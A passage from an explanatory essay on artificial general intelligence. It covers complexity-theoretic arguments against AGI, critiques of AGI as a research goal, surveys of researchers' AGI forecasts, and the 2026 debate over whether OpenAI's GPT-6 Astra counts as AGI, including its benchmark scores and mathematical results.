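2. Give it the samples from any Perfect-vs-Chance problem, treating the strings as situations and the last bits as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh samples, repeat the process several times and keep the best program.
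4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist, because otherwise no short program could have done so. If it doesn't, there is almost certainly no perfect program, because the method would have found a good one.
5. The method has now solved an NP-hard problem quickly, which contradicts the assumption. No such method exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call such systems "decoys" and expect them to go wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive they look. They argue that building one ability at a time would not help, because a quick way to build and combine the parts would also be a quick way to build the whole.

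### The missing people

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the flaw is in the second step. The proof assumes a method that is good at learning human behaviour, but such a method might still fail on the samples in a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, which can come from any source that a computer can imitate quickly. If the method has to handle every such source, the proof works but is no longer about human behaviour. It shows that no fast method can learn every easily computed rule from examples, which computer scientists already accepted.

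Nothing in the mathematics refers to human beings, so Guerzhoy replaced human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same proof implies that no program can learn to label these photographs, but AlexNet learned to do so in 2012. It would even imply that no program can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players, for instance, nearly always make legal moves. A problem that is intractable in general can be easy in the cases that matter, so a proof about people would have to use facts about people. This also undermines the claim that Dr. Ingenia has an easier task than a real engineer. Dr. Ingenia has better data than any real engineer, but needs a learning method that can handle every possible source rather than just one.

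Repairing the proof would be difficult. It would first require a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. An alternative would be to find some part of that behaviour that no machine can learn, such as encrypting messages by hand with a secret key. Nobody can predict the result without the key, but being unable to do so hardly shows a lack of intelligence, and the task may become easy if the training data include the intermediate steps. Every learning method also favours some patterns over others by design. A network designed for images learns them much faster than a blind search would, and nobody has ruled out a design that suits human behaviour.

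Van Rooij and colleagues' low bar also counts against their conclusion, because a language model continues human writing far more accurately than a random choice of words would. The researchers allow that learning may succeed in very simple situations, but human writing is not that simple, since one page takes tens of thousands of bits to encode.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) offers a broader reply based on evolution. If physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language, and the task is intractable, then either the standard assumption of complexity theory is false or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This does not quite answer the theorem, because evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour. A child does learn from such samples, and comes to behave like a person within a few years, with the help of a brain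 that evolution had already shaped.

The theorem still shows that no fast method can learn everything, however much data and computing power it has. Anyone who expects AGI from learning is therefore assuming that human behaviour has patterns that suit the method. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved this assumption, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

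### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that pursuing AGI makes six existing problems in the field worse. This objection could hold even if AGI is achievable.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use the same word and assume they want the same thing | News reports that repeat claims about AGI without asking what it means |
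| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts make claims hard to test | A paper that credited a model with "imagination" for linking objects to their visual context |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers treat a choice about which abilities matter as purely technical | Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence |
| Goal lottery | Incentives or luck determine the goal, whatever its merits | Competing for the top score on a benchmark |
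| Generality debt | Developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it should do | Papers that never say which of at least eight meanings of "general" they intend |
| Normalized exclusion | A few people set goals that affect everyone | Universities with a fraction of the companies' computing power |

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals and to involve more disciplines, and more of the people affected, in choosing them. Their examples show that the traps they describe are real, but not that people who aim at AGI fall into them more often than other researchers do. They blame a goal lottery for the long neglect of neural networks while industry invested in expert systems. But expert systems had the kind of specific goals they recommend, so this example counts against their proposal.

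If the field must have a single goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". This is at least as vague as AGI. They argue that there are established ways to check whether a technology meets people's needs, which is true of a particular tool for particular users but much less so of a whole field.

### One intelligence or many

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a single underlying factor, called g. The psychologist Gary Lupyan disputes that explanation. He told Scientific American that schoolchildren now pass calculus, which was beyond almost everyone a few centuries ago, because societies know more and teach different things, not because the children are more intelligent than their ancestors.

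Like LeCun, Alison Gopnik, who studies how children learn, denies that general intelligence exists. She argues that mental abilities can conflict. Young children's minds change easily, which lets them learn quickly but makes them poor at long-term planning. Her argument is good evidence against treating intelligence as a single quantity, but weaker evidence against AGI, because a machine could switch between a system that learns quickly and one that plans well.

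Melanie Mitchell objects that exams designed for people can greatly exaggerate how general a machine is, because abilities that go together in people need not go together in machines. A person who passes the bar exam can usually do many things the exam does not cover. A machine with the same score may be repeating its training data, and Mitchell warns that it will not necessarily be able to do what that person could do.

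Mitchell also observes that common definitions of AGI dropped physical work once it became clear that robots would keep struggling to handle objects. The forecast that *Life* attributed to Minsky in 1970 included greasing a car. Later definitions covered only what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Removing the hardest tasks from the definition makes AGI easier to reach without any progress in AI.

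### Whom the word serves

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue that the term's vagueness is useful to its promoters. They say definitions of AGI mostly suit whoever is trying to build it, and cite OpenAI's charter, its contract with Microsoft and Mark Zuckerberg's lack of a short definition. Ilya Sutskever, as OpenAI's chief scientist, led colleagues in chants of "Feel the AGI!" Hanna and Bender think the term inspires the awe that "AI" did before marketers overused it, and lets companies collect private and public money without answering for results.

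Hanna and Bender also see effects on policy. At Donald Trump's January 2025 press conference for Stargate, a huge programme of AI data centres, the investor Masayoshi Son promised that AGI was coming "very, very soon". Hanna and Bender think such promises also helped to motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed that year.

Critics are right that a company benefits from a goal too vague for anyone to hold it to. But a precise definition can also serve AGI's promoters. The profit threshold reported from OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was exact, and it protected investors. The term's usefulness to promoters also doesn't show that AGI is impossible, just as a company's advertising for a drug doesn't show that the drug is ineffective.

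Some researchers objected to the term "AGI" for a different reason. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI when the term became popular, considers it "a pejorative" because it implied that everyone else in the field was working on something trivial. She notes that some of this supposedly trivial work, such as game-playing programs, later helped advance machine intelligence.

### Can a vague goal be a good one?

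Useful research often begins with a goal that nobody can define. In 1928 the mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any statement of formal logic is valid, although nobody had yet defined "mechanical procedure". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing supplied definitions in 1936 and showed that no such procedure exists. This work helped found computer science. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept part of this point. They consider disagreements about the meaning of "privacy" and "fairness" legitimate and even useful, as long as researchers are open about them.

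Church's and Turing's definitions of computability turned out to be equivalent, but definitions of AGI have not yet converged. Those of Legg and Hutter, Morris and colleagues, and Hendrycks's team can still lead to different conclusions about the same machine.

François Chollet, who designed a well-known set of AI puzzles called ARC, proposes that instead of using a fixed list of tasks, we should say AGI has arrived when nobody can devise tests that are easy for people but impossible for AI. This definition allows for changing ideas of what AGI must do, but nobody could be certain it had been met, since someone might think of a new test the next day. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues worry that ARC has become a benchmark that companies chase for publicity. They cannot rule out a better definition, but they think the words "intelligence" and "general" would continue to attract hype however carefully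 researchers defined them.

### If a machine did every job

If a machine trained on human data could do every human job, including a mathematician's, Penrose could still argue that it did not understand what it was doing, but he could no longer argue that the work required an insight computers lack. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem about arbitrary data would still be true, but their forecast would have failed, unless they replied that doing people's jobs is different from behaving like people.

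Most of the dispute over definitions would matter little in practice, since such a machine would meet nearly all of them. Gopnik might still be right that it had many abilities and no single general intelligence, but the distinction would not matter to employers. Objections about who chose the goal, who was left out and who profits would become much more pressing.

Van Rooij and colleagues' original complaint would also stand. They are cognitive scientists, and they are most troubled that others in their field treat AI systems as models of the human mind. Many sorting methods produce the same sorted list, so the list does not show which method a computer used. In the same way, a machine could do everything people do without showing psychologists how people do it.

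## What surveys of AI researchers show

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are among the best known of many thousands of AI researchers, and they may not think like the rest. Surveys give a better idea of the range of opinion, though their results depend heavily on whom the organisers ask and how they word the questions.

### The first polls

The oldest poll described in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) dates from 1972. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long computers would take to reach adult human intelligence. In the published figures, 17 per cent said 20 years, 19 per cent said 50 and 25 per cent said more than 50. These figures omit more than a third of the answers.

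In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference to mark fifty years since the summer project. The organisers asked the audience, in almost the words of the 1955 proposal, when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 41 per cent said in more than 50 years and another 41 per cent said never.

People at AGI meetings were far more hopeful. Goertzel and two colleagues polled 21 participants at the 2009 AGI conference, who thought there was an even chance that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2040 and do Nobel-quality research by 2045.

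Müller and Bostrom, both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, polled four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", avoiding terms like "AGI" and "singularity" that might have put some people off. They also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of such a machine appearing.

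| Group | Replies | Median date for a 50% chance | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% |
| Participants in two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% |
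| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% |

The AGI group was probably the closest to transhumanism, since Goertzel had helped to start its main conference. Its members expected human-level AI only ten years earlier than the most cited authors did, but the two groups differed much more about how it would be built and what would follow. Of the AGI group, 46 per cent chose brain emulation, the technique behind mind uploading, as one of the most promising approaches, while none of the most cited authors did. On average, the AGI group gave a combined 52 per cent chance to an extremely good or a catastrophic outcome for humanity, compared with 28 per cent among the most cited authors.

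The overall date of 2040 depends heavily on who replied. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts, while 72 came from a specialism whose members might be expected to favour early dates. Some sceptics also did not take part. Hubert Dreyfus, who had been a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused to answer and called the questionnaire "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other non-respondents to answer, but only three did, too few to show whether the rest were more sceptical.

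Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. About 30 people ticked a box to say that no method would ever contribute to such a machine, but only seven said the chance of one would never reach 50 per cent.

A survey at three AI conferences in 2018 also found that forecasts varied with the audience. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports that people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than people at two general AI conferences.

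### Two wordings, 69 years apart

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reached many more people. In October 2023 they emailed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before and offered $50 for a reply. They received 2,778 replies, from 15 per cent of the working addresses.

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of two questions. The first was when unaided machines would be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second was when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. For both questions, Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each set of three pairs and averaged the curves.

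| | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

These dates are in the wrong order. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had the same mismatch. Its 352 researchers gave an even chance of automating every task by 2061, but put an even chance of automating every occupation 122 years away, in about 2138.

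Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or ignored the instruction about adoption. The question about occupations also came at the end of a series, after respondents had given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers and named a job that would be among the last to be automated.

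That last step may matter a good deal, because it draws attention to the jobs that are hardest to automate, and somebody who has just been thinking about those will naturally give a late date. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' respondents expected machines to be able to do 90 per cent of human tasks in 25 years but 99 per cent only in 50, so they thought going from 90 to 99 per cent would take as long as going from today's level to 90.

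A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and the other half how high the chance would be after a given number of years. For the question about tasks, the first half put a 50 per cent chance 17 years away, and the second half put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

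Estimates of risk can be even more sensitive to how the question is asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which people put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events as a guide, their estimate was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

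O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that surveys of this kind treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hide how much they disagree. They also note that the organisation behind the 2023 survey focuses on existential risk. Their own survey asked respondents what worried them most about AI, and only 3 per cent named existential risk. In Grace and colleagues' survey, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The two findings are compatible, because a person can believe in a 5 per cent risk of extinction and still worry more about fraud or unemployment.

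### Doubts about scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field (AAAI 2025). Of the 475 respondents, two-thirds were in universities, about a fifth were students and more than half were in North America. In the wording that O'Donovan and colleagues quote, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. In a separate question, 77 per cent gave priority to systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23 per cent to the direct pursuit of AGI.

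Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, so the 76 per cent may be fewer than 361 people. The number who answered varied widely by topic. Slightly over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, for example, but only 31 per cent answered those on robots and other AI with a body.

The result is consistent with LeCun's view of the method, but it does not imply that AGI is impossible. Many respondents had another method in mind. Sixty-two per cent said that at least half of a system with human-level reasoning would have to consist of symbolic techniques, the older kind of AI that works with explicit rules and logic.

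Language models have improved greatly since then, but not through scaling alone. Developers also trained them to reason at length and to use tools, including programs that check their work. Whether this counts against the 76 per cent depends on what "current AI approaches" covers. If it means making the models of 2024 larger, the respondents may well have been right. If it covers neural networks in general, their doubts now look weaker, because neural networks have improved without the large amount of hand-written logic that most of them thought necessary.

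### The surveys published in 2026

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers whether "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable". Of 4,260 respondents, 51 per cent agreed, 24 per cent disagreed and 25 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed. The survey took place in the summer of 2024, and the results appeared in March 2026. Its sample is the largest of the surveys discussed here, but only about 4 per cent of the people invited responded.

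"Inevitable" is also a stronger word than "possible". Someone who thinks AGI could be built but that governments might prevent it should disagree with the statement, so not all of the 24 per cent who disagreed think AGI is impossible. Respondents had to supply their own definition of AGI.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has run a regular panel of AI experts since June 2025. The panel also includes "superforecasters", most of whom earned the title by finishing in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

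In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when it expected AGI. To qualify, a commercial system must outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks they do, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

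These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, and the median expert thought there was an 80 per cent chance of that. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore nearer

0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent.

For the overall chance of AGI to reach 50 per cent, the chance assuming it comes this century must reach 62.5 per cent (0.5 / 0.8). The experts put this second chance at 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, so it would reach 62.5 per cent in about 2057. This is a rough calculation because it combines the medians of separate answers.

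The panellists were also predicting their own opinions, since they were asked when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. People may keep arguing for years after a machine meets the definition.

### How such forecasts have turned out

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years after making their predictions, and experts' dates looked no different from non-experts'. A date 20 years away is soon enough to interest people, but few of them will hold the forecaster to it because it is so distant.

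Surveys would show the same habit if the date kept moving back as the years passed.

| Asked in | Standard | 50% chance by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | About 27 |
| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | Every or almost every task | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 | 38 |
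| 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 | 24 |
| 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation, if this century | 2050 | 24 |

From 2016 to 2022 the forecast date hardly moved, so the expected wait shortened by about a year for every year that passed, as it should with a stable forecast. Over the next year, in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, the date moved 13 years earlier. The 2026 figure comes from different people answering a different question, so it does not show that the date has started moving later.

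The average forecast can stay the same even when individual forecasters change their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a 2019 survey that included some of the 2016 respondents. Their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was small enough for this to be chance. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) covers some forecasters who publish their own dates. Most of those who changed their dates during 2025 moved them later, and all who changed them in early 2026 moved them earlier.

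Forecasts for 2047 can't be checked yet, but some of the nearer ones have already failed. In 2023, respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million-dollar prize each. Less than three years later, as Axios reported, OpenAI's Astra had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. When asked in the same survey which jobs machines would take over last, respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics.

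The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made a similar mistake. The median expert expected the best score on a test of hard programming problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model scored 33 per cent on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed.

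Simon and the other early optimists erred in the opposite direction, so there is no simple correction to apply. Accuracy on short-term forecasts also doesn't show whose AGI forecasts to trust. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that entrants in an open forecasting contest for 2025 were about right on test scores. Their median date for human-level AI was 2030, far earlier than the panel's. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that entrants who expected human-level AI by 2030 had done about as well in the contest as those who expected it later.

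## Claims that AGI has already arrived

The median forecast for AGI in the latest surveys is around 2050, but some researchers and executives think it already exists. Some of them count a system as AGI if it can do a wide range of tasks, even if it has weaknesses. Others haven't explained what standard they use.

### General but weak

In October 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig published an essay titled "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here". They treat generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions, as Agüera y Arcas later explained to Musser. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models were barely articulate, but people could ask them for almost anything, including things nobody had trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the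 models of 2023 to ENIAC, a 1945 machine that people now call the first general-purpose electronic computer, although any phone outperforms it.

Agüera y Arcas argues that language models are general even though they learn only one task, predicting the next word, because doing this for any text takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader capacity. He accepts that language and reasoning are separable in people, since those who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. But he finds no such separation in the models, which can also use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

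The essay identifies a real difference between ChatGPT and Deep Blue. But its standard for AGI is easy to meet because it sets no minimum level of skill. DeepMind's scale placed the same models at "Emerging AGI", the lowest grade above "No AI".

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks went further in a *Nature* comment in February 2026, arguing that language models had reached human-level general intelligence. They said a machine need not be perfect or competent in every field, since no person is, and need not have a body or learn as people do. They inferred general intelligence from what the models could do, as people infer it in one another. Melanie Mitchell's warning about exams applies to this inference, since a machine with one ability may lack others that usually accompany it in people.

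### The release of Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that people might one day see the model as the arrival of AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. NDTV quotes him as adding, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

Brockman was most impressed by Astra's ability to operate a computer through the screen, as a person does. He told Stratechery that OpenAI had been aiming for this since November 2015. Until recently, programmers had to connect an AI to each piece of software separately, which much software did not allow. A model that can use any program is not limited to the tasks its makers prepared for, so this ability is a sensible reason to call it more general. But Astra was not yet reliable at this, scoring 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer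 use.

OpenAI did not formally declare AGI. When a journalist asked about this, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, since the Microsoft clause had gone, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). OpenAI's official posts listed test scores without mentioning AGI. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reports that the launch materials left out GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable work. GDPval was the test closest to the definition in OpenAI's charter, though its omission doesn't show that Astra did badly on it.

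Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, was less cautious. "AGI has arrived," he wrote on X on 6 September, in reply to the head of Crusoe, the company that built the Texas data centre. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had made the chips and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February. On the same day Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay calling for extreme caution, arguing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

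Huang did not define AGI in his September post. On a podcast in March, he had defined it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, found no mention of that standard in the post. By Fortune's count, it was the third time Huang had declared that AGI had arrived.

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested to Roytburg that interest rates would be a better guide than technology shares to whether investors believe such claims. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about one point to real (after-inflation) interest rates. Real rates had risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra's release added little. Interest rates are evidence only of expected growth, which may lag behind the machine's abilities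 because businesses may take years to make use of it.

### Five sceptics and their reasons

Gary Marcus objected that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, and asked whether Nvidia's chief had a financial incentive. That incentive is a good reason to want evidence from someone else, though it doesn't make the claim false. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and felt vindicated that it built explicit symbolic models of its surroundings, which he had recommended for years. But nobody outside OpenAI knew how robust this ability was. He expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

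Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, doubted that Astra matched the whole range of human abilities. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he was confident that an eight-year-old could do some trivial things that Astra could not. This is a prediction rather than a finding, but it offers a good test of any definition that requires a machine to do virtually everything people can.

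Ben Goertzel, who had used Astra, told Musser that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself. He thought it still lacked a creative spark. His first observation is an odd reason to deny that Astra is AGI, since most definitions require only that a machine match people. The observation also covers only the jobs he gave Astra, and an expert who knows which jobs suit a model will see fewer of its failures than Walsh's eight-year-old would.

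Joscha Bach objects to how much text and computing power such models need. He said a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. But neither Astra nor people meet this standard, so it describes something beyond human-level intelligence.

Besides the definition in its charter, OpenAI has described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". In the same Information Age article, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asked which humans, at what, and with which tools. She didn't think Astra had achieved AGI, because no definition was stable enough to support the claim. Her reasoning applies equally to confident claims that Astra is not AGI.

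### Two scores on the same games

The AGI Society, which grew out of Goertzel's circle, published an assessment on 10 September that measured Astra against the tests researchers had proposed over the years. Astra's scores on tests of mathematics, science, programming and office work ranged from 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, to 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. The society had to rely on earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace test, which asks whether a machine can produce something its designers cannot account for.

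Other proposed tests require a body. In the coffee test, suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Astra would need a robot to attempt it. In the employment test, proposed by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, machines must be able to do the jobs people are paid for, many of which are physical.

Brockman's best evidence was ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of François Chollet's puzzles. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra on the same games, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, each with a different harness, the program that passes the game to the model and returns its moves.

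The standard harness treats every company's model alike. In it, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes during the game. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. ARC Prize ran both with different amounts of reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
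| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did almost perfectly even at the lowest effort setting when its earlier reasoning was preserved. Without that reasoning, extra effort generally helped, but Astra never did as well. This suggests that Astra could work out the games but was much worse at deciding what to write down for later.

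People remember their earlier moves, so the higher score is the fairer comparison with them. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of moves among those who completed each level as its baseline. With OpenAI's features and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to continue to need fewer moves than AI. But it also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and Astra did not do so.

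ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but it did not claim that Astra met this definition. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks. The count of moves also leaves out everything Astra learned in training, which is Bach's complaint.

### Ten abilities and ten tasks

Dan Hendrycks's team proposed a broader measure in 2025. It defines AGI as matching the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and is based on a model of human intelligence by the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Ten abilities are worth up to 10 points each, so the total is a percentage.

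| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scores 57 out of 100, as Fortune also reports, including zero for storing memories. Perfect scores in every other category would raise its total to 90. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so a model that solved a famous open problem would not score any higher. That is reasonable in a comparison with an educated adult, who cannot solve one either. It also explains how a machine can far surpass people in one field and still fall short of AGI.

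Marcus prefers a list of tasks. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks: four for ordinary adults, two for experts and four for the most accomplished people. Marcus and Brundage agreed that doing eight of them would be strong evidence of generality.

| Whose level | Tasks |
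|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; understand a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most accomplished people | Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer; write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar; make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize; convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

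If AI has succeeded at eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. On the day of Astra's release, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

A machine that did the first six tasks perfectly would still have to do two of the last four, so almost no human being could pass. Forrester therefore accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus had helped to develop Hendrycks's definition but turned to his own list when Huang spoke. The standard is high for human-level intelligence, but the bet is older than both Astra and the definition, so Marcus did not invent it to answer Huang. He and Brundage also made the list easier for a machine by leaving out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

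Astra's results are relevant to two of the tasks but do not establish that it can complete either. ARC-AGI-3 shows that it can learn simple new games quickly, but the bet covers almost any video game. Astra has also converted a major proof into a form that a computer can check, but passing requires a machine to do this for 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

### New proofs and the charge of unoriginality

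That proof solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a Millennium Prize problem about whether smooth solutions to the equations of fluid motion always stay smooth or can break down. OpenAI disclosed the solution within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements. According to the AGI Society, an unreleased model more capable than Astra had found the proof, which Astra then formalised and verified.

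Two more results followed that autumn. One was a proof, found with AI in November, of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and dates from 1859. The other gave the exact speed limit for multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Andreas Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes how it came in two parts. In October OpenAI published an AI-generated method that multiplies two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 operations, and outside researchers have since re-proved it. In November OpenAI added a proof that no method can do better, with the exponent formalised in the proof checker Lean. The method taught in schools takes about n³. For a million rows, and ignoring constant factors, that is

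(10⁶)^2.25 ≈ 3 × 10¹³ operations instead of (10⁶)³ = 10¹⁸.

Decades of human work had brought the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the final answer to be 2.

These results refute the claim that AI can only repeat what people have already written, because nobody had written the answers. The matrix result is especially strong evidence, since a machine that only repeated expert opinion would have favoured 2. It is also hard to say that such systems lack all creativity if finding a proof that eluded mathematicians for over a century counts as creative.

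A narrower form of the charge still holds. People had posed all three problems, and a computer can check a proof line by line, so a machine can try many ideas and discard the failures. This fits Marcus's expectation about where the models would do best. In 1905 Einstein had to decide what the problem was as well as solve it, and Hassabis's test requires the same. A Pulitzer-level novel is difficult in another way, because no program can verify that it is good.

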